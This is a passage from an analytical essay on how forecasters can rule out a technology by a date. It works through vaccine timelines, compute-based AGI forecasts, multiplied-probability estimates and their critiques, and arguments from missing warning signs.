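The first two rows describe work that scientists had finished before the epidemic began, so less work remained in January 2020 than when Hilleman started in 1963. The steps in the next three rows mostly required money. A company would not normally risk making doses that it would have to throw away if the vaccine failed its trial.

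The severity of the epidemic also helped. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 participants, and enough of them had to catch the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. The virus was spreading so widely that 170 cases had accumulated in the trial by mid-November. Some Ebola vaccine trials in 2015 couldn't measure protection because the outbreak faded first.

A forecaster could still have found a real minimum by adding up the steps. Moderna took nine weeks from choosing its sequence to injecting the first volunteer. Early safety tests would take another two months, a large two-dose trial would take three months, including two months of follow-up, and review would take three weeks. The total is almost eight months, ending in early September. So a forecaster in January could have ruled out a vaccine tested to that standard by June, but not by December.

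Even that minimum depended on rules that governments could change. Russia registered a vaccine in August 2020, before it had run a large trial. Whether a forecast came true also depended on what counted as having a vaccine. Pfizer's vaccine had only emergency authorisation in the United States until August 2021, and by the end of 2020 Americans had received only about 3 million doses. Frazier had been talking about vaccinating the public as well as inventing a vaccine, and by that standard he was closer to the truth.

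Confidence in a vaccine by December 2020 still would not have been justified. Most experimental vaccines fail. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, and more than forty years later nobody has one that works. A forecaster in early 2020 might reasonably have given a COVID-19 vaccine a 20% chance by the end of the year. The four-year record didn't justify lowering that to 1%, because nobody had shown that development had to take that long.

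### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computing to train transformative AI. She measured computing in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, had taken about 10²³ FLOPs.

Nobody knew how many FLOP transformative AI would need, so Cotra took several estimates from biology. Her lowest "anchor" was the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Her highest was the computing that all animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution. The anchors in between assumed an artificial network comparable to the brain, and differed in how long a stretch of behaviour it would have to learn from at a time. She weighted the anchors and combined them.

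She then forecast how fast developers would close the distance. What counts is *effective* computing, the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. If algorithms improve so that half as many operations give the same result, effective computing doubles. The time needed is

*years = log(computing required ÷ computing available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)*

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that most of her method has held up well, including her forecast of spending on data centres, but that she badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and later measurements put the improvement at about 200%. As a result, by Alexander's figures, effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected.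 *Takeoff speeds update*, which reruns a later model by Davidson with newer data, gives about 12-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap at each rate, starting in 2020, and leaves out everything else in the models.

| Yearly growth in effective computing | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date reached |
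|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (old assumption, *Takeoff speeds update*) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (old assumption, Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (newer data, Alexander) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold (newer data, *Takeoff speeds update*) | 11 | 2031 |

The two reviews disagree about what the old models assumed, but whichever is right, the newer growth rate makes the date at least ten years earlier. Changing the estimate of how much computing AI needs matters much less. If AI needs ten times as much as Cotra thought, growth of 10.7-fold a year makes up the difference in about a year.

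Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't work directly on a system that nobody had trained. Alexander says later research suggested the opposite, because progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

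Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this at the time and warned that a complicated model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for important quantities such as algorithmic progress. A forecaster who had allowed for anything from 2.5-fold to 12-fold growth would have got dates from 2031 to 2050, and couldn't have treated an early date as a remote possibility. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as today's typical forecasts.

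AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say that Cotra's date was wrong. Her forecast of the inputs was wrong, but the corrected date also has weaknesses. *Takeoff speeds update* moves Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. The newer growth figures alone move it only to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from an estimate that AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which the update describes as hard to ground in evidence. Anyone who is sure of AGI by 2030 because of this model is relying on that estimate.

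### Epoch AI's limits on scaling to 2030

If developers run short of electricity or chips, computing power could stop growing before it reaches whatever level AGI requires. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|
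| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 GW |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 GW |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100 chips |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion word fragments or their equivalent |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Delays in current chip networks |

Latency limits training because a model learns from its data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time to pass through the model. Larger batches help, but less and less beyond a certain size.

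Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint. Epoch estimated the power needed from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on chips needing 27 megawatts. The larger run would need 5,000 times as much computing. But Epoch expected chips to become four times more efficient, simpler arithmetic to save another factor of two, and training to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. Multiplying 27 megawatts by 5,000/24 gives about 6 GW.

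Lead times don't rule out 6 GW by 2030. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that any planned American power station could support an on-site data centre above 3 GW by then, but a data centre can also draw on the grid, and developers can split a training run between several sites. Epoch AI also estimated that companies could add a lot of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to.

Supply has since grown quickly. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that American AI data centres might have about 30 GW of power by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres worldwide already had about that much at the end of 2025. The two figures cover different areas, but they suggest that the 2024 projection was cautious.

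Epoch AI finds that the power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and puts the current leader, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 950 MW. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, Epoch AI reported in June 2026. The largest site on its list of future leaders is a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2.3 GW in May 2028. If the power record kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2, it would be about 4.7 GW by then, so growth in power will slow unless companies add to their plans.

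The trend in training could continue even if the power of the largest site grew more slowly than it has recently. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. If that continues, the leading system of June 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 GW of power and would cost $200 billion, according to the figures quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. To get from 2.3 GW in May 2028 to 9 GW in June 2030, the largest site's power would have to double about every 12 or 13 months, which is slower than the recent pace.

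Chip supply may limit training more than recent growth suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold growth, developers would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the first half of 2029. But the computing power of newly added AI chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training grew no faster than that, the same run would not come until around the start of 2032. A single run uses only about 2.5% of existing chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Developers can raise that share, so training can grow faster than chip supply for a while, but not indefinitely.

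### From computing to ability

Limits like these can justify ruling out an *input*. For example, a training run of 10³³ FLOP by the end of 2030 would need 200 times as much computing as the top of Epoch AI's range for what chip supply would allow, and 500 times the top of its range for power. Even if both ranges were ten times too low, the run would still exceed them by factors of 20 and 50.

Ruling out AGI by the end of 2030 also requires the premise that AGI needs more computing than developers will have. Nobody has measured such a minimum. Cotra's anchors were mainly estimates of how much would be *enough*, which may be far more than is necessary. The human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, doesn't supply a minimum either. On Cotra's figure, it does about 10²⁴ FLOP of computing while a person grows up, and Grok 4's training used about 500 times that. The requirement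 could still be much higher than 10²⁴ FLOP, because a baby's brain starts with structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and the lifetime figure may therefore leave out most of the work. But that possibility doesn't establish that the requirement is higher.

Effective computing can also keep growing when physical computing is limited. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. At that rate, effective computing would rise 81-fold in four years even if the number of operations stopped growing. The rate might not last, because researchers may need more computing to discover better algorithms, and *AI in 2030* mentions some evidence that they do. A power shortage could then slow both the growth of computing and the improvement of algorithms.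 A forecaster who cites the shortage to rule out a technology by a given date would have to show how much it would slow them.

Plentiful computing doesn't show that AGI is coming, either. In *Biological anchors external review*, Jennifer Lin gave reasons to doubt that scaling up the AI designs of 2022 would produce AGI. She also questioned whether even the evolutionary anchor sets an upper limit on the computing needed. To use it that way, researchers would have to specify a set of designs that contains a workable one and that a computer could search efficiently, which nobody knows how to do. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the computing of those of 2025, but says that this can't predict when general intelligence will arrive. Existing tests may leave out the tasks that AI finds hardest, and more computing may not fix some of its weaknesses.

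Lead times put firmer limits on what AI can *do to the world* by a given date. Epoch AI argues in the same report that the drugs regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development, so AI is unlikely to contribute to an approved drug by then under current rules. This argument is strong for a drug first designed in 2029, since ordinary clinical trials take years however good the design is. It is much weaker for drugs that AI helped to design earlier. Insilico Medicine had one for a lung disease in mid-stage trials by 2024. Governments could also shorten trials again in another pandemic.

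## Multiplying the steps that must all happen

Often a technology depends on several uncertain steps that must all succeed, even though each could be finished by the date. A forecaster can estimate the chance of each step and multiply the chances together. If a first fusion plant needs a working magnet, a licence and a buyer, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones are in place, the plant has a 12.5% chance of arriving by the date.

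In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this method to estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. This excludes an AI that outdoes every scientist but costs $1,000 an hour, as well as a cheap one that can draft contracts but not lay bricks.

They listed ten events and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones happen. The last column of the table gives the running product of these estimates.

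| Event | Chance, given the events above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Somebody finds a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
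| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Most of the reduction comes from the five technical and industrial steps, whose probabilities multiply to 1.06%, compared with 38% for the five social steps. Someone who ruled out interference from war, law or a slump would still get about 1%. Someone who was sure that AI would become cheap enough, but accepted the other nine probabilities, would get 2.5%.

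Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to enter their own probabilities, and predict that few will get an overall figure above 10%. If all ten steps were equally likely, each would need a 79% chance for the overall probability to reach 10%, and a 93% chance for it to reach 50%. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. They defend the result by arguing that they have not overlooked parallel routes to transformative AGI and that their probabilities are truly conditional.

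The 0.4% estimate for 2043 also depends heavily on the date. When they reran the estimate for 2100, they got 41%. Sanders, who works at OpenAI, guessed about 3% for 2053 in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper. So if AI were ten years ahead of their schedule, the chance for 2043 would be about 3%. A planner who gives that a one in four chance should use 0.75 × 0.4% + 0.25 × 3%, or 1.05%, which is above a 1% threshold.

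### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose ten steps each have a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%.

Now suppose that progress will turn out to be either fast or slow, with an even chance of each. In the fast world every step has a 90% chance, and in the slow world every step has a 30% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, because that is the average of 90% and 30%. But the chance that all ten succeed is

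*0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17%*

Nearly all of it comes from the fast world. The slow world contributes about 3 in a million.

The rule for multiplying probabilities gives the same answer if the forecaster uses the right ones. For three steps the rule is

*P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)*

In the example, the first step has a 60% chance. If it succeeds, the fast world becomes more likely, so the second step has a 75% chance. With each further success, the chance rises to 84% for the third step and about 90% by the sixth. A forecaster who uses 60% for all ten steps applies the correct formula to the wrong numbers and gets an answer 29 times too low.

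Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and should have better than even chances in the last two. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, accepts that a low figure might have been reasonable in advance, since Trump's victory surprised many people, but criticizes the use of 50% for the later stages.

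The entry also warns that anyone can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. This works partly because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities. Ten steps that each have a 98% chance will all succeed 82% of the time, but someone who never gives a step more than 90% will put the same outcome at 35%.

None of this is a reason to stop multiplying. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) contrasts Yudkowsky's point with the opposite mistake of failing to multiply the probabilities of a chain of independent events. A rocket with ten independent parts, each essential and 90% reliable, will fail about two times in three, so an engineer who considered each part only on its own would be far too confident about the launch.

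### When one success makes up for another failure

Even perfect conditional probabilities don't help if some of the steps aren't necessary. That was the main objection of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote on the forum that the estimation strategy "looks crazy to me."

The running cost of an AI system depends on how many operations it needs and how much each one costs. If better algorithms cut the number of operations a thousandfold, chips don't have to improve as much. Suppose the goal is a 10,000-fold reduction in running cost, and algorithms and chips are each equally likely to improve 10-fold, 100-fold or 1,000-fold, independently of each other. A forecaster who required at least a 100-fold gain from both would put the chance of success at 4/9, or 44%. The real chance is 6/9, or 67%, because a 1,000-fold gain in one is enough even if the other improves only 10-fold.

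Christiano compared the paper's reasoning to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average at 1 in 32, because each quantity has an even chance of being above its own average. The correct answer is one half.

Sanders denied making this mistake and said the paper multiplied conditional probabilities, some of them very different from the unconditional ones. For example, it assumed that a world on course for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than the world of 2023, and would have much cheaper chips. It also assumed that such a world would face higher risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics.

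The reply partly answers the worry about correlation, although readers still have to judge whether the authors raised their figures enough. It does not answer Christiano, who was right that conditional probabilities don't fix the five-quantities example. The fifth quantity has an even chance of being above average whatever the first four are, so 1 in 32 is a correct product of conditional probabilities, but it is the probability that all five are above average, which is not the probability needed.

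This problem is clearest in the derailment steps. A war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, would probably slow AI down, but AI could still reach the standard by 2043 if it had been on course for 2035. Christiano thought the 70% for war was really a correction for delay, and that an estimate with several such corrections should also include some for things that speed progress up.

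Another commenter on the forum tried adding them. The commenter gave three scenarios a 5% chance each of putting the world back on course: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an AGI that was still too expensive to qualify, and an investment boom. The chance of at least one doing so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, which raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the total is about 3%. Sanders replied that the paper had given these scenarios no explicit probability, that including them led to much higher numbers, and that it was "very reasonable to do so." He also accepted that the figure for a Taiwan war might be too pessimistic, because chip production would presumably be less concentrated in Taiwan after growing massively.

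That is a large concession for a paper that claims not to have neglected other routes. But the commenter's 5% figures had no more evidence behind them than the numbers they were meant to correct. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post, describes how a long list of alternatives can inflate a probability just as a long list of requirements can shrink it. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one works. If the true figure for each is 0.5%, that chance is about 5%. The commenter had seen part of this difficulty, noting that a world that isn't on course may be decades behind, so it is harder to put that world on course than to push a world that is barely on course off it.

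### A price based on the brain

The 16% for running costs is the lowest figure in the table. To reach it, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared the computing that $25 an hour could buy with an estimate of the computing done by the human brain, somewhat as Cotra had done for training. They thought software and hardware together would have to improve at least 100,000-fold on the cost efficiency of 2023, or on the efficiency of the brain.

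As Christiano read it, the estimate allowed 1 to 10 million operations each time a synapse (a connection between two nerve cells) fires, or 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second for the whole brain. In 2023, $25 an hour was enough to rent roughly ten leading AI chips, which together did about 10¹⁶ operations a second. He objected that with that many operations per firing, copying what the brain's visual areas do would take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used. Yet AI already matched people on a range of visual tests.

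He had a sharper test in driving, which he supposed takes about a tenth of the brain. Even if AI were a thousand times more efficient than the brain estimate implies, a self-driving car would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second, and he believed that existing cars had about 10¹⁴. If so, they had far too little computing to drive well, however good their algorithms. But the paper also treated the slow progress of self-driving cars as a sign that the algorithms are hard to find and that AI learns slowly in the physical world. It therefore lowered two of the ten probabilities because of the same slow progress, although by its own brain estimate a lack of computing would have been enough to explain it.

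Sanders answered that he and his co-author did not think AI had to simulate neurons precisely, and that AI was already far better than people at some tasks. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism, because the paper does allow for AI much more efficient than the brain, and gave a thousandfold improvement a 20% chance. He still thought 20% was too low, since software had often improved that much in 20 years.

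### How much AI would speed up its own development

Christiano and Sanders agreed that they differed most over how fast AI would improve itself. If AI systems did most AI research by 2035, better algorithms, cheaper computing and better robots might all follow quickly, as in the fast world of the example. The 16%, the 40% and both 60% figures would then be much too low.

Sanders expected some acceleration. He thought a human-level AI hired at a human wage might be three or four times as productive as a person, since it could work day and night. But research also needs computers and time for experiments. If labour and equipment contribute equally, with diminishing returns to each, then four times the labour roughly doubles the output (√4 = 2). That is reasonable if the number of workers stays the same. By the same formula, a company that could afford a hundred AI researchers for every human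 one would get ten times the output. The acceleration therefore depends on the price of AI labour, which is one of the things the paper was meant to forecast.

A reply defending the paper in the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* makes the stronger point that an AGI can't help build the computers needed to train it. Only earlier systems can do that, such as specialised AI or an AGI that is still too expensive. This limits how early the acceleration can begin, but not what an expensive AGI could do afterwards to make its successors cheap. The paper's definition allows plenty of time for that, because an AGI that costs $1,000 an hour may arrive years before one that costs $25.

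Learning in the physical world is also hard to speed up. Christiano argued that developers can run 10,000 copies of a system at once, so that it gathers experience far faster than a person. Sanders agreed for games like Go, where a computer can simulate every move and score the result, but he found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children at once. He acknowledged that an AI might instead learn to do AI research first and then carry over what it had learned to other tasks.

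### The ten steps since 2023

About a sixth of the period from the paper's publication to 2043 has passed, and some of the steps have moved.

Production of chips and power has grown quickly. Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 gigawatts for AI data centres at the end of 2025 supports raising the 46%, but not to 100%, because the paper had already assumed much faster construction.

For costs to fall by a factor of 100,000 over about twenty years, what a dollar buys must grow by roughly 80% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of developing a system of fixed ability falls threefold a year. If the cost of running one fell as fast, it would fall 100,000-fold in ten and a half years. The two costs may not fall together, and nobody knows whether the factor of 100,000 was right, but 16% still looks low.

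Learning in the physical world has been slower but has not stalled. In 2017 Christiano expected the public to be able to hail a self-driving taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, but by then they could do so in one at most. By the end of 2025, Waymo was selling driverless rides in five American metropolitan areas. Robot prices have fallen faster than robots' abilities have improved. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree announced a humanoid robot for about $6,000, but no robot at any price can do most manual jobs.

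No war, law, pandemic or depression has derailed AI since 2023. OpenAI's pause in some internal work on Astra in August 2026 was a small delay caused by AI. If the paper's derailment risks were spread evenly over the period, avoiding them for the first sixth would raise the chance of avoiding them all from 38% to 44%. That barely changes the total, and the technical steps matter far more. A reader who changed the probabilities for running costs to 50% and for chips and power to 80%, and left the other three technical steps alone, would get a total of about 2.5%.

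Both replacements are judgements, but they are at least as well supported as the originals, so at a 1% threshold the paper's exclusion is assumption-based. Its case that transformative AGI by 2043 is *unlikely* is much stronger, because doing nearly all work, including manual work, for $25 an hour is a very high standard.

### Checking a product of probabilities

For each step, a forecaster should ask whether the technology could still arrive on time if that step failed. If it could, the forecaster has to add the probability of it arriving without that step, or replace several steps with one. For transformative AGI, it would be better to estimate the cost of an hour's work directly, taking algorithms, chips and robots into account together, than to treat each as a separate step.

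A forecaster can check in two ways whether the probabilities are conditional. Changing the order of the steps should not change the product, because P(A) × P(B|A) equals P(B) × P(A|B). Splitting a step in two should not change it either. If robots have a 60% chance of becoming both cheap and good, the probabilities of "cheap" and "good, given cheap" must multiply to 60%. A forecaster who enters 60% for each lowers the total to 36% without any new evidence.

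The method should also give sensible probabilities for technologies whose outcomes are known. In January 2020 a forecaster might have listed seven steps to a COVID-19 vaccine by December: a target, a candidate, safety, effectiveness, enough infections in the trial, manufacture and review. At 60% each, the product is 2.8%. But a severe epidemic made several of these steps more likely together, because it brought money for factories, faster reviews and plenty of infections. The test has to include both successes like this one and failures such as the AIDS vaccine, because a method that gave every technology 0.4% would score well if tested only on failures.

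Christiano said a good record on historical cases would outweigh his doubts about the method. Both authors have forecasting records. In June 2020 Allyn-Feuer called it more likely than not that COVID-19 vaccines would prove highly effective and be in wide use late that year. Sanders won a top prize in SciCast, a technology forecasting tournament with about 10,000 participants, on questions such as how efficient a new kind of solar cell would become. He advised against putting much weight on this, and neither record shows how accurate either author is when multiplying the probabilities of ten steps over twenty years.

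## Trend lines and missing warning signs

Sceptics often rule a technology out without listing the steps that remain, arguing that if it were close there would be signs, and nobody sees any. For some technologies this is a strong argument. Anyone who meant to have a hundred fusion plants running by 2030 would already be buying land and ordering turbines, and the turbine makers would know about it. The argument is much weaker when the signs come late or appear where few people can see them.

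### What a missing sign is worth

A *precursor* is an earlier achievement that people would expect to see before the technology itself. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving within the window and is waiting for a working prototype. Some technologies get as far as a prototype and then fail, so the forecaster would expect to see one by now in 20% of the cases where the technology isn't coming. If it is coming, the forecaster would expect one by now 90% of the time. No prototype has appeared. The chance of that is 10% if the technology is coming and 80% if it isn't, so the new probability is

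*(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 1.4%*

If there was only a 50% chance that a prototype would have appeared by now, its absence lowers the 10% estimate only to 6.5%. To get below a 1% threshold from this sign alone, the forecaster would have to be about 93% sure that a prototype would have appeared.

A forecaster can count the absence of a prototype as evidence against the technology only if they would raise their estimate when one appeared. If the chance of seeing a prototype is 90% when the technology will arrive by the date and 20% when it won't, seeing one should raise the probability of arrival from 10% to 33%.

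The timing of a warning sign matters as much as its reliability. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten years, spread equally across the years, and a warning sign always appears exactly two years before it arrives and never otherwise. If the sign is missing today, the technology won't arrive in the next two years. But its chance of arriving within ten years only falls from 10% to 8.2%, because most of the possible arrival dates are too far off for the sign to have appeared yet.

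A sign can also appear without outsiders seeing it. If the prototype would exist 90% of the time but its builders would keep it secret in nearly half of those cases, outsiders' estimate is back at 6.5%. American physicists stopped publishing most of their work on nuclear fission in 1940. Two years later, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Someone waiting for a published breakthrough would have taken the lack of papers as a sign that a bomb was not close.

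AI companies also keep their newest models to themselves for months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by a combined index of test scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the acceleration shows up only when the unreleased models are included. Outsiders still can't check most of METR's finding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR warned that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real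 improvement.

### The fire-alarm argument

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they sat alone, but 10% of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care. On Yudkowsky's account, people who see smoke check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by going.

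Yudkowsky expected signs that AGI was approaching, but none that people would generally accept as a warning. People can respond to any achievement short of AGI by saying that the task was easier than it looked, and sometimes they will be right. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned at least as much about chess as about progress towards AGI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" examines why leading researchers thought AGI was decades away. He kept finding the same reasons in their articles: they didn't know how to build it with present tools, their own work was very hard, and their systems plainly lacked common sense. He thought all of this would remain true until shortly before AGI arrived. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because the easier problems can be left to students. Wilbur Wright told his brother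 that flight was fifty years off only two years before they flew. If experts would say the same things five years before AGI as fifty years before it, those statements have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they are almost no help in telling which of the two is the case.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which most of the speakers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said that a robot wouldn't put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and another said that AI wouldn't score 80% or 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had no model of AI progress behind its confidence. That seems too harsh, because identifying the least impressive thing AI can't do is harder than naming something well beyond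 its abilities. We can be sure that nobody will run a marathon in an hour next year even if we don't know how many seconds will come off the record. Still, anyone who rules out AGI for ten years should be able to name a few lesser things that AI won't do within two, so that other people can check.

Readers raised several objections when Yudkowsky published the argument. One said that it wasn't probabilistic enough, because absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. Another compared AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The roller always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up, and is right to, because the chance on each roll is 5%. This seems to me the better objection, because it limits what his argument can show. If the last years before AGI look no different from earlier ones, the lack of signs is no reason to lower or raise the probability.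 Everyone is left with the estimate they had before looking for signs, such as Davidson's 8%.

A third reader noted that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, and suggested that forecasters could train themselves similarly by agreeing in advance which achievement should change their minds. Another proposed asking researchers to name such an achievement and say how much warning it would give.

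Yudkowsky's examples also come from inventions that surprised people. With some other technologies, outsiders can often see the later steps, such as the large trials before a vaccine is approved or the construction of a power station. If one of those steps hasn't happened yet, that can rule out an early date.

### A case from 2025, a year later

Bouchard's 2025 post arguing against AGI by 2032 relies heavily on missing warning signs. Bouchard argued that if AI models were really becoming intelligent, they would be able to carry out tasks on a computer, speed up programmers and earn money for the companies that use them. Some of the evidence on these signs has become outdated faster than the rest.

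The claim about computer tasks has held up worst. Bouchard wrote that AI models were terrible at "agentic" work, in which a model takes many actions by itself, and didn't expect rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of the company's own research tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are the company's own estimates, and agents still fail at most of the longer tasks. But the success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones in seven months, which is hard to describe as slow improvement.

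For programmers, Bouchard cited an experiment that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI. METR later tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. The new estimates suggested a speed-up but were too uncertain to be conclusive, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI. The 19% figure therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and is not strong evidence about 2032.

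The experiment also found that the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% *faster*, and this result has held up better. It is a good reason to distrust the Anthropic employees who told METR that the company's newest model made them 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR itself treated those answers as very weak evidence.

Bouchard's point about money has held up best. The consulting firm McKinsey (2026) reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

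Suppose, for illustration, that large profits by 2026 would have a 40% chance of appearing if AGI is coming by 2032, since companies can be slow to reorganise, and a 15% chance if it isn't. Their absence would then lower a 10% estimate of AGI by 2032 to 7.3%. Getting from 10% to the post's figure of 1 in 1,000 would take about 14 independent pieces of evidence of that strength. Bouchard's pieces of evidence aren't independent, because unreliable AI models would explain the poor agents, the slow programmers and the missing profits.

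Bouchard also thinks AGI needs a new approach to AI, and that even if somebody found one soon, it would be extremely unlikely to lead to AGI within seven years. A commenter replied that the language models of 2025 would have sounded absurd to someone in 2018, when their approach amounted to a paper or two, and suggested starting with odds closer to 50% that a new approach would get there in seven years. Bouchard answered, correctly, that progress isn't the same as enough progress, and described the lower estimate as an intuition from watching the field.

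Bouchard also cited two prominent researchers who have their own plans for AGI. Yann LeCun expected his to take "at least a decade and probably much more". Richard Sutton gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030. It isn't clear whether Sutton meant that anyone would have built AGI by then, and Bouchard treated both figures as goals rather than forecasts. But a 25% chance of having the necessary understanding two years before the window closes is odd support for a probability below 1 in 1,000.

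### Scores near zero

Scores on AI tests may rise within months, even when a low score looks like a very clear missing warning sign. In April 2025 Bouchard pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and on which leading models scored about zero. One reader replied that models might soon "grok" such puzzles and jump to high scores, as they had on other tests. By that autumn Bouchard described the best score as under 30%.

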